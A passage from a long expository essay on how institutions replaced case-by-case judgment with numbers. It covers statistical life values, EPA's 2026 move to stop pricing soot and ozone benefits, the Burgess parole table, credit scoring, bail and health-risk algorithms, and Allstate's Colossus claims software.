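Together, the residents would pay $20 million to prevent two deaths, or $10 million per death. A filter that did this for $15 million would pass a cost-benefit test, and one that cost $25 million would fail. The $10 million figure applies only to small risks, so it doesn't mean that any resident has agreed to die for that amount.

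Carlson had come close to the same calculation. Carlson reported that Air Force pilots accepted an extra risk of death of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% a year for about $2,280 in additional pay, but never divided the pay by the risk, which gives between $491,000 and $983,000 per life. Banzhaf's explanation is that a pilot choosing a job thinks only about risk, while a public agency thinks about the number of deaths. Schelling joined the two by arguing that the agency should use the pilot's valuation.

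Schelling's method still requires value judgments. What people will pay depends on how much money they have. In a poorer city where each resident would pay $8, the same filter would prevent the same two deaths, but the benefit would be valued at $8 million and the $15 million filter would fail the cost-benefit test. American agencies generally avoid this result by using one national figure for everyone, which is a decision to value people's safety equally even though they would pay different amounts for it. The method also assumes that people have a sensible view of what avoiding a 1-in-500,000 risk is worth, which is doubtful.

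Schelling hoped to avoid the moral argument about pricing lives, but the argument continued because of the name he gave the measure, the "value of a statistical life". The economist Trudy Ann Cameron has proposed replacing it with "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks", because the public takes the current term to mean the price of a person. Banzhaf suspects that the ambiguity helped the idea to spread. The term suited both agencies, which want a value for each life their policies save, and economists, who can measure only a value for risk.

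### Prices on lives in federal rules

In February 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that agencies had to set out the costs and benefits of any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, including benefits that could not be expressed in money. They could not publish such a rule until the White House budget office had reviewed it. President Clinton kept the system in 1993 but told agencies to give more attention to effects that are hard to quantify and to who gains and who loses.

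Reagan's budget office put agencies under the kind of pressure that the railroads had exerted in Porter's account. Critics accused the office of using its reviews to delay rules and of stressing industry's costs over the public's benefits. An agency that wanted a rule therefore had a strong incentive to assign the rule's benefits the highest value it could defend.

But the formula never gained full authority. The orders govern the internal management of the executive branch, and courts don't enforce them. Some laws also bar agencies from weighing costs against benefits. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national limits for common pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when setting them. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental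 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, observe that agencies often can't use these analyses as the legal basis for a rule but rely on them to justify it in public.

In 2003, the public paid close attention to EPA's use of a lower value of a statistical life for elderly people than for younger people, which reflected the fewer years elderly people had left. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", members of Congress took up the complaint, and EPA retreated. Economists such as W. Kip Viscusi saw this as political interference in rational policy. The sociologist Marion Fourcade answered that economists are one voice among several in a debate about social values, and that the public has a right to reject pricing altogether.

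Suppose an agency can afford only one of two rules. A rule on air pollution would prevent 100 deaths among people with 10 years left to live, and a rule on road safety would prevent 40 deaths among people with 40 years left. The air rule would save more lives, 100 to 40, but the road rule would save more years of life, 1,600 to 1,000. Medical and traffic data cannot show which unit is right. Using the single value that EPA went back to is also an ethical judgment, because it counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 25, though it had attracted less attention than a discount for older people.

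### The argument over pricing

Viscusi defends pricing as a way to get a value counted at all. Banzhaf recounts that Viscusi began by criticizing government analyses of dams, which favored construction partly because ecological damage had no price. Pricing the damage would let analysts weigh it against the value of the electricity. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues that people fear vivid dangers and neglect dull ones, and that a full list of costs and benefits helps correct this. If one rule prevents a death for every $100 million it costs and another for every $2 million, moving $100 million from the first to the second would prevent 50 deaths instead of one.

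The political scientist Steven Kelman objected in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that some acts are right even when their costs exceed their benefits. His example is an old man in Nazi Germany who would lose his pension if he spoke out against Hitler, and whose protest would change nothing. Putting a price on something can also reduce its value, since declaring that it is not for sale is one way to value it.

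Kelman also noted that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The city's residents might pay $20 each for cleaner air but demand $100 each to accept an equal increase in pollution, which would raise the value of a statistical life from $10 million to $50 million. To choose between those figures, an agency has to decide whether the residents already have a right to clean air. The choice matters most when a government repeals a protection.

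In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that prices for life, health and nature are meaningless and that adding them up conceals who gets hurt. They also object to discounting, which at 3% a year makes a death 50 years from now count for less than a quarter of a death today. One of their examples is a study, done for the tobacco company Philip Morris, that counted the money the Czech government saved when smokers died early.

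Ackerman and Heinzerling agree with Viscusi that benefits without a price tend to drop out of the total. Viscusi would price them, while Ackerman and Heinzerling would stop relying on the total. Their alternative is practical, since Congress already requires something like it for national air quality limits. But an official who sets a limit without a price still has to decide how strict to make it, and that decision implies a value, as RAND's economists said of the generals. The case for pricing seems strongest when an agency will add up the costs in dollars anyway, while the objection is more persuasive when the law already gives people a right to protection.

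### EPA stops pricing soot and ozone

Fine particles, often called soot, are less than 2.5 micrometers across and can cause early death. For decades, reducing exposure to them has accounted for most of the estimated dollar benefits of federal regulation. In January 2026, when EPA issued a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, it stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone.

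In its analysis of that rule, EPA (2026) wrote that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly criticized a shortcut that multiplies each ton of pollution by a national average value, although the harm depends on the weather and on how many people live downwind. It also argued that the effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner. EPA would therefore report only tons of emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling", but it gave no date for when that might be. It would seek peer review for any new methods.

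Under the previous administration, EPA had valued the health benefits of a stricter version of the rule at $107 million to $505 million. For the weaker final version, it estimated that turbine operators would save a net $34 million to $87 million through 2032 at a 3% discount rate, but it gave no dollar figure for health. The final rule would cut nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the proposal. On March 16, the day the rule took effect, Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups petitioned EPA to reconsider it. A correction that EPA (2026) prepared in mid-2026 dealt only with technical and typographical errors.

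*The New York Times* ran the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars". Arnold & Porter consider the headline misleading because the Clean Air Act never let EPA set turbine limits by weighing costs against the dollar value of health benefits. An EPA spokesperson said in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that the agency can consider and value health without putting a dollar figure on it.

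Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, replied that leaving benefits out falsely implies that they are zero, and that people can learn almost nothing about health from tons of emissions. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that EPA had long published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. They also dispute EPA's suggestion that harm below the national air quality limit may need separate treatment. They write that the evidence supports no safe threshold, and that some recent studies find each added unit of pollution does more harm at low concentrations. Even The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), which agrees that EPA used to exaggerate these benefits, rejects leaving them out.

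The critics are most convincing when they compare how EPA treated benefits and costs. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that the turbine analysis has six lines on cost uncertainty. EPA had no data on what the simplest controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the price of a different technology and warned that the result was probably too high. It could have given a rough number for the health benefits too, with a warning about its uncertainty.

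EPA soon extended the practice to a second rule. On February 24 it repealed the tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants that it had adopted in 2024. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares EPA's analyses of the two decisions. In 2024 EPA expected the tighter limits to cost $790 million over ten years and to bring $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. In 2026 it counted $670 million in savings for power plants from the repeal and put no price on the extra soot, ozone or carbon dioxide.

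On the 2024 figures, though, the priced benefits were only about half the costs. EPA had adopted the limits anyway, partly because it thought cutting mercury had large benefits that it couldn't price. So the repeal could probably have passed a test that included the health prices, and leaving them out hid a loss but probably didn't change the result. At $10 million per statistical life, and ignoring discounting, 67 additional deaths over the decade would cancel the $670 million in savings. Without a precise model of the deaths, EPA could still have asked whether there were likely to be more or fewer than 67. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even test when benefits are hard to quantify.

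Uncertainty matters much less for the national soot standard, which EPA tightened in 2024. Robinson reports a central estimate of about $590 million in costs for 2032 against more than $22 billion in benefits. Even if EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of 37, they would still cover the costs. The agency nevertheless asked a federal appeals court to strike down the standard, arguing that its former leaders should have considered the costs to business. Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* that the court unanimously refused on June 26, which leaves the standard in force for now.

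On September 14, EPA (2026) repealed most greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and announced savings of more than $300 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health benefits lost through that repeal alone are worth more than twice the savings EPA announced. It also estimates that the repeal and other rollbacks, both finished and proposed, including those for cars, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. Hubbell, one of the paper's three authors, once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for pricing clean air.

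The duty to price benefits comes mainly from presidential orders, so an agency that stops pricing them answers chiefly to the White House. RAND's analysts had to answer to generals who had flown bombers, but people who breathe soot have no similar power over EPA's economists. Robinson expects the pause to last because EPA has lost many of the staff and much of the money it would need to improve its models.

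## How risk scores replaced case-by-case judgment of people

Parole boards and loan officers used to judge people one at a time, often face to face. Risk scores took over part of that work by ranking people according to their estimated chance of a bad outcome, such as breaking parole or failing to repay a loan. American parole officials began using scores in the early 1930s. Lenders didn't start until the late 1950s, but they came to rely on scores sooner than parole officials did, and far more widely.

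### The Illinois parole table

In the 1920s, most people sent to prison in Illinois had no fixed release date, and parole officials decided when each could leave. Harcourt (2003) reports in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* that a supervisor and three assistants were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each inmate and relied mainly on the prosecutor's statement. The files were so jumbled that researchers sometimes needed three days to sort and read one.

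The system also had a corruption scandal, which *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) recounts. In 1926, prisoners murdered a deputy warden during an escape. Police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The state brought in outside experts, including Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago.

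This fits Porter's argument that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. Saving labor seems to have mattered less. In 1927, before Burgess reported, the legislature enlarged the board to a supervisor and nine members, who began interviewing most prisoners three or four times. Harcourt thinks a lack of money had delayed statistical methods, because someone had to collect and organize the records.

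Burgess took the records of 3,000 men whom the board had paroled, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and classified them by 21 factors, including the crime, the man's work record, his father's nationality, his neighborhood and his "social type", such as hobo, gangster or farm boy. He then worked out how often the men in each category had violated parole. A man got one point for every factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than the average. At Joliet prison the average was 28.4%, so a farm boy (16.7%) earned a point for social type and a hobo (70.5%) did not. Burgess then added up each man's points and calculated the violation rate for each range of scores.

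Schuessler (1955) reprints the resulting table in *Parole Prediction*. It covers 1,000 men, probably the Joliet group, since the average violation rates are almost identical.

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

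### What the cut-off decides

The table gives a risk for each group but doesn't settle which men to release. For that, the board must compare two mistakes. It can release a man who goes on to violate parole, or it can hold a man who would have kept to it. Suppose a wrong release counts *k* times as much as a wrong refusal, and *p* is the chance that a man will violate. Releasing him then has an expected cost of *kp*, and refusing him has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The board should refuse when *kp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

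*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If a wrong release counts four times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 20%, and the board would refuse the 595 of the 1,000 men who have 11 points or fewer. If the two mistakes count equally, the threshold is 50%, and the board would refuse only the 110 men with 6 points or fewer.

At the 20% threshold, 338 of the 595 men refused would have kept their parole, and 28 of those released would violate it. At 50%, the board would wrongly hold only 34 men, but 209 of those it released would violate. The fate of 485 men depends on *k*, and no amount of data on parole violations can supply it. (For the commercial lender in the earlier loan example, *k* was 10.)

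The definition of a violation matters almost as much. Burgess divided violations into minor and major ones, and the percentages above include both. If the board counted only major violations and kept the 20% threshold, it would refuse 397 men instead of 595. The other 198 are the men with 10 or 11 points, whose risk falls below 20% without the minor violations.

How the factors were weighted may have mattered less. Burgess's critics objected at once that giving every factor one point ignored that some predicted violations much better than others. But when the criminologist George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, the two methods ranked the men in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Later work weakened that finding but did not overturn it.

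### How well the tables worked, and who used them

All these calculations optimistically assume that the percentages would hold for new prisoners. Burgess tested the points on the same men whose records he had used to assign them. The table also included only men the board had chosen to parole, so nobody knew how the men it had refused would have behaved.

Even on its own data, the table was only slightly better than a crude guess. Predicting that all 1,000 men would succeed would produce 285 errors, while predicting failure only for the men above 50% risk would produce 243, or 15% fewer. Schuessler reports that 22 published tables of this kind reduced errors by 16% on average. Most prisoners had scores close to the average, and for them the table was hardly more informative than the overall rate.

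The tables also went out of date. In a test on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were consistently lower than the state's 1938 table had predicted, by about 13 percent on average. A board using the old table would have denied some men parole because of how earlier parolees had behaved. Lloyd Ohlin, who studied more than 8,000 Illinois cases, found a way to update the table each year using the latest parolees' first twelve months. He also found that 12 factors worked as well as 21.

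In 1934, the Illinois prison actuary Ferris Laune asked several inmates for their hunches about which of 150 fellow prisoners would succeed on parole. By 1950, researchers knew how 110 of them had done. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much more accurate than predicting from the overall success rate.

Illinois began using the Burgess system in 1932 and 1933, and by 1939 its parole board employed three sociologists and actuaries. They predicted each prisoner's chance of success on parole, but the board still made the decision. Harcourt reports that as late as 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. The federal government and California adopted scores in the 1970s, and another 26 states had done so by 2004. Illinois had stopped by then because it abolished release by parole board in the late 1970s.

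The scores also became narrower. The federal version had seven factors, most of them about past offending, and an early California version had four, one of which was race. A score with fewer factors is quicker to fill in, but a board that uses a score built mainly on a man's record gives little weight to what he has done since.

### Eugenic ideas in the first scores

Stevenson and Cox trace this neglect of reform to the first crime prediction scores. They argue that these scores grew out of eugenic criminology, which attributed most crime to an inborn defect in certain kinds of people and called for confining them indefinitely. Parole was supposed to separate "normal" offenders, whom prison might reform, from those it could not reform.

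Burgess's factors support their reading. They included a prisoner's "mental age", a concept associated with supposed feeblemindedness, and the psychiatrists' classification of his personality. Only his punishment record measured his conduct in prison. A man who learned a trade or gave up drinking there would not improve his score, so the scale makes more sense as a ranking of fixed criminal tendencies than as a measure of reform.

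The evidence about Burgess himself is weaker. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his textbook praised a eugenicist who wanted to segregate "defective" people during their reproductive years. But Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that most educated Americans held such beliefs in the 1920s, and Burgess was best known for studying how poverty and unstable neighborhoods produce crime. Others went further. Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a parole score with "black marks" for unfavorable traits, including being Black. At Harvard, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck developed their own scores and wanted special tribunals to identify incorrigible offenders and lock them up for life.

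Stevenson and Cox don't think this history automatically condemns today's scores, and they note that officials could use a score to decide who gets support. Burgess similarly wrote that when a man was as likely to fail as to succeed, the board didn't have to hold him to the end of his sentence and could instead place him carefully and supervise him closely. The threshold formula leaves out that option because it allows only release or refusal, so somebody has already decided what the board can do with a risky man before anyone chooses *k*.

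### How lenders came to use scores

In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in California to sell businesses statistical tools for everyday decisions. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how they wrote to fifty of the country's largest lenders about scoring loan applicants. Only one replied, a finance company in St. Louis. By 1958 it was using their scorecards, and by 1960 Fair and Isaac had a system for all 800 of its offices.

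The scorecard was a printed sheet. A clerk could ask the applicant each question, look up the points for the answer, and add them up without a calculator. The lender's managers chose the cut-off score. They could keep lending the same amount with fewer defaults, or lend more without raising the default rate.

Making a scorecard took far more work than using one. Analysts traveled to loan offices and photographed handwritten ledgers page by page. Women working at home then turned the entries into numerical codes for a few cents per application. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad loan. Some lenders used a single missed payment, while others required two in a year or three months of nonpayment. A custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop.

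The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the same pattern of costs, in which a scoring system is expensive to set up but scoring a few million applications costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred. In the delegation inequality, *F* is large and *c*ₘ is close to zero, so scoring favors lenders with many similar applications. Some of Fair and Isaac's customers recovered the cost just by buying fewer credit reports, because they could decide some applications from the scorecard without one. At $2 a report, a lender would have to skip 16,000 reports to recover $32,000.

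Credit scoring systems sold slowly for years. According to Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* (vaticination means prophecy), large retail chains were the main adopters in the 1960s, partly because they had already computerized their billing. Banks held back, and in 1974 an industry representative told Congress that formal scoring would freeze the criteria for credit and take away lenders' freedom to decide whom to lend to.

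That year Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which, with later amendments, barred lenders from using sex, marital status, race, religion and several other traits in credit decisions. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act defined an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. Rona-Tas argues that scoring made banks "litigation-proof" against discrimination claims. That is probably too strong, since rules defining a sound system do not give banks immunity. But a bank with a scorecard could at least show that race and sex were not among its criteria, which is much harder for a bank that relies on hundreds of loan officers.

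Congress had made a public value judgment by banning lenders from using certain criteria. At congressional hearings in 1979, Fair, the best-known expert on scoring, argued that lenders should be free to use any variable that improved prediction, including race. Congress kept the ban. Rona-Tas adds that protection depended on political influence, since renters and people in unpopular zip codes had no strong lobby and got no protection at first.

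Scoring spread quickly after 1974. The Federal Reserve Board reports that most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers were using it by the end of the decade. In the 1980s Fair and Isaac's company began building general scores from the files of credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment histories. A lender too small or too new to have enough records could then buy a score instead of a $32,000 scorecard.

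Mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s, after encouragement from Freddie Mac, a federally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Credit Scoring and Small Business Loans*, Freddie Mac suggested that lenders give applicants who scored above 660 only a limited review by a person, give those from 620 to 660 a full one, and approve anyone lower only with great caution. Each lender still had to choose its own cut-offs based on how much risk it wanted.

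### Hours saved on small-business loans

Small-business lending shows most clearly how much labor scoring saved. American Banker's *Credit Scoring*, an interview from about 1995, cites a study that found traditional lenders spent more than 12.5 hours processing each loan. A manager at Fair and Isaac's company said a fully automated decision took 15 to 20 minutes. The manager was selling the product, but American Banker's *Would Credit Scoring Backfire in a Recession?* reports a similar drop, from an average of 12 hours to as little as 25 minutes.

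At $30 an hour, spending 12.5 hours reading a loan file cost $375, while spending 20 minutes on a scored application cost $10. A bank that expected to earn $300 on a small loan would therefore make money only if it used a score. Scoring replaced loan officers, but it also made some loans worth considering. Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001), in *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending*, found that large banks that used scoring had an 8.4% higher share of small-business loans in their portfolios, equal to about $4 billion per bank. The Federal Reserve Board doubts that lenders could have offered credit cards on today's scale and terms without scoring.

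Large banks were quick to adopt credit scores for small-business loans. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) reports that a little over 70% of the larger banks that responded to a Federal Reserve survey in early 1997 used them. Banks that use scores may still leave the decision to a person. *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* (deBanked, 2024) reports from a survey of banks of all sizes that only 3% approve small-business loans automatically, and less than 1% would do so for a loan of $250,000. Many small banks have too few applications to justify a scoring system, and 30% of banks can approve a simple loan within a day anyway. For multimillion-dollar loans to large companies, the Federal Reserve Board considers individual judgment the only practical method, since every deal is different.

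### Why lenders moved faster than parole boards

Lenders adopted risk scores faster than parole systems did. Most of the largest lenders were using scorecards about twenty years after the first commercial one appeared. Nearly thirty years after Illinois adopted its parole table, only one other state had anything similar. Yet a lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan, which might seem a reason to be careful about letting a formula decide.

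In the inequality, though, bearing a large share of the harm discourages an institution from delegating only when the machine makes more mistakes than the staff. A lender could find out whether it did, because its ledgers showed within a year or two which loans had gone bad, and the lender would have lost money if the scores had failed. But the ledgers did not show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

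Lenders also agreed on one aim, repayment, while the Illinois board had several. Its chairman said the board considered a man's history, habits, conduct in prison and the impression he made in repeated interviews. He also said that a man should first serve long enough to deter others. Predicting parole violations doesn't help decide how long that is, so a prisoner with a 2% risk could still, in the board's view, need to serve another three years.

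Scoring also saved less in parole than in lending, because only ten people made the parole decisions for all of Illinois and the state had to hire actuaries to produce the scores. Those ten would also have given up their own authority, whereas bank managers took authority from their loan officers and gained more control over them. That may explain why the board kept the score as advice.

Scores predict whether a borrower will miss payments, but Rona-Tas points out that this differs from whether the bank will make a profit. About two in five American cardholders paid their balance in full each month and so borrowed for free, while a customer who defaulted late might already have paid a lot of interest. Banks predicted nonpayment partly because most of them couldn't calculate the profit on each account, and partly because they and their customers thought that people who pay their debts deserve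 credit.

### Statistical prediction against expert judgment

Lenders adopted scores with little proof that they beat loan officers. Nobody had reported a controlled comparison, according to a 1979 review quoted by Rona-Tas and often cited in favor of scoring. Some studies found that applicants whom officers approved despite low scores tended to default. But those studies left out applicants whom officers had refused despite adequate scores, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

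The choice of statistical method also affected who got credit. Rona-Tas ran three common methods on the same British loan data, and all three gave the same prediction for only 63% of the borrowers. About a fifth of those shared predictions were wrong.

Burgess's study compared its statistical predictions of how the men would do with those of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. The evidence from other fields is much stronger. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons and found that simple statistical rules nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

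In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They clearly beat the experts in up to half of the studies and lost in at most one in seven, depending on how large a gap counts as a win. The experts' experience did not change the result, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Rona-Tas notes that only five of the 136 studies dealt with economic questions. The statistical method did better in four of those, but by more than a small margin in only two.

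All of these contests tested predictions, and none tested how much a wrong refusal should matter.

The most careful test in criminal justice concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used the records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear and tested it on cases that were not in its training data.

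The researchers lacked the same kind of data as Burgess and the lenders, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. They got around this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but differed in leniency. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of a stricter judge. The outcomes were known because the lenient judges had released everyone the algorithm selected. With the same number of extra people in jail, the algorithm prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did.

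A broader simulation estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These estimates are less certain because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The researchers varied that assumption and still found large gains.

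The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence or letting a parent keep a job. The researchers checked several of these and found that the algorithm could also reduce rearrests and racial disparities. But the two main results describe different policies. A city that chooses the 24.7% result jails as many people as before and gets more defendants to court, while one that chooses the 41.9% result lets thousands of people go home and accepts the old rate of missed court dates. A better algorithm would widen the options, but the city would still have to choose between them.

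### The health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and many use a commercial risk score to decide who is sick enough to enroll. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used score with the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

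The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a convenient choice because insurance claims record it in the same unit for every patient, and sicker people tend to cost more. The score did not use race, and it predicted cost well for both groups.

But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because poorer access to treatment meant they received less care. This made them look healthier. The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if they scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that if patients with equal scores had been equally sick, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those considered automatically, rather than 17.7%.

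Someone chose to predict cost because it was the easiest outcome to obtain, much as Allegheny County's developers predicted foster care placements and lenders predicted missed payments. That choice was enough to make Black patients' illnesses count for less, without anyone deciding that they should. An insurer might want to predict cost because it pays the bills, but the hospital was using the prediction to decide who needed help.

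When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess of illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The fix used data the company already had, but it didn't settle whom the program was for. A count of chronic illnesses favors the sickest patients, while a nurse's visits may do more good for someone who is less ill but about to get worse. To select those patients, the hospital would need to estimate how much each person would benefit, which is harder to learn from records than cost or illness.

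## How offices turned discretion into rules, and when they took the formula back

A clerk with a printed scorecard could decide on a loan without a computer, because the lender had already turned the decision into questions and points. Public offices also often wrote rules for how staff should decide before using a machine to apply them.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described the earlier way of working among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. They have more cases than time, and the rules rarely cover everything that comes up, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In the benefits office, a caseworker who never asks about relatives in other towns has in effect decided that those relatives' needs don't count.

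### From caseworkers to system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace how this discretion disappeared from Dutch student grants. At first, officials treated a grant as a favor. They might guess a shopkeeper's income when the family kept poor accounts, or give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. But officials also knew many of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing.

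Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. To print standard letters, the agency had to define standard types of decision. That required a standard way of assessing students, which determined what information to collect. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, a person looked at an application only if the student objected. At each step, the rules were written before the computer applied them, often to make that possible.

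Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. That year, the government introduced fixed penalties together with a computer system that issued them using photographs from roadside cameras. Driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit then carried the same fine whatever the circumstances, even if a sign was missing.

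Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the system, creating what they call a "system-level bureaucracy". When a law is vague, the designers must choose a definition that a computer can apply. The designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A mistake like this affects every student in the same position, whereas the department head's views on cars affected only the students he noticed.

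The change also removed some bad judgment. A computer can't judge people by whether they arrived by car, for example. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. They expect the change mainly in large, centralized agencies whose laws have an "if this, then that" structure, and they leave open whether it will reach teaching or nursing. Language models may weaken that limit, since they can read an untidy letter without anyone first defining the categories.

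### The price of a thumb

Payment for injuries went through the same stages over a much longer time. Around the year 600, the laws of King Æthelberht of Kent set payments of 50 shillings for an eye, 20 for a thumb, 11 for a little finger and 6 for a ring finger. Modern workers' compensation laws have similar schedules. A US federal employee receives 312 weeks of compensation for losing an arm at work, 75 for a thumb and 46 for a first finger. The weekly rate is two-thirds of pay, or three-quarters for a worker with dependents.

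A worker without dependents who earns $900 a week would therefore get $45,000 for losing a thumb, and one who earns half as much would get $22,500. A surgeon and an administrator on the same salary would get the same amount for a lost finger, though only the surgeon might have to give up the job. Legislators accepted this imprecision because a fixed list avoids a hearing about what each injury has cost each worker. Workers gave up the right to sue their employers and no longer had to prove that the employer was at fault.

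These schedules don't cover pain. Someone hurt by a careless driver can claim for pain from the driver's insurer, and most American states have no price list for it. Claims adjusters, the insurer's employees who negotiate settlements, used to rely on experience and local jury awards.

### Colossus and the price of pain

In the 1990s the American insurer Allstate began using a program called Colossus to guide its settlement offers. According to the Consumer Federation of America, programs of this kind put a dollar value on pain, suffering and anguish, but not on medical bills or lost income, and often produce a range of offers.

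The adjuster enters details from the medical records into Colossus. *What Is Colossus Claims Software?*, by Morgan & Morgan, a law firm that represents claimants, describes more than 600 injury codes and a system of "severity points". Dizziness, muscle spasms, restricted movement, anxiety, a hospital stay or a lasting impairment can raise the offer. A symptom adds nothing to the offer if the doctor didn't record it or the adjuster didn't enter it.

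The insurer also converts points into money by comparing the claim with past settlements. As a simplified example, suppose a neck injury gets 50 points and past settlements imply $150 a point. The offer is then $7,500. If the insurer leaves its most expensive settlements out of the comparison and the rate falls to $120, the offer for the same injury drops to $6,000.

Allstate stood to save on staff time and payouts. Miller & Zois, another claimants' law firm, reports that Allstate wanted to standardize its claims and that the program was marketed as a way to pay less for injuries. The firm also says the system identifies lawyers who will settle rather than sue. If so, two people with the same injury could receive different offers because of the lawyers they hired. Both firms make money from disputes with insurers, so their accounts need independent confirmation.

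State regulators spent 18 months examining Allstate's practices. CLM, a claims industry association, reports that they obtained data on nearly 2 million claims and reviewed more than a million pages of documents. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 in *Allstate's use of Colossus cleared* (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". The examiners found irregularities in its use but no "systemic or institutional underpayment". Allstate agreed to change some procedures and pay 45 states $10 million, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. The payment was about $5 for each claim in the data, so Allstate could have covered it with a tiny reduction in the average payout. Allstate stressed the finding that Colossus made settlements more objective and efficient, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay $10M to states in claims handling settlement*.

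A class action filed in Arkansas in 2005 accused the program's seller and dozens of insurers of using such software to underpay claims. Several defendants settled, so the case did not establish whether their offers had been too low.

"Underpayment" is hard to define here because pain has no correct price. Examiners can check whether an insurer followed its own procedures or paid less than it used to, but the old payments also came from bargaining between an insurer and people who needed money. Hunter (2014), writing to regulators for the Consumer Federation, objected to any valuation based on other people's injuries because each person experiences pain differently. That objection would also rule out much of what adjusters and lawyers have always done. A better objection is that the insurer alone chose which past cases counted. The regulators wanted Colossus to be a guide and not a "controlling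 factor". Whether it is only a guide depends on whether an adjuster can go above its range without having to explain it to a manager.

### When a measure replaces its purpose

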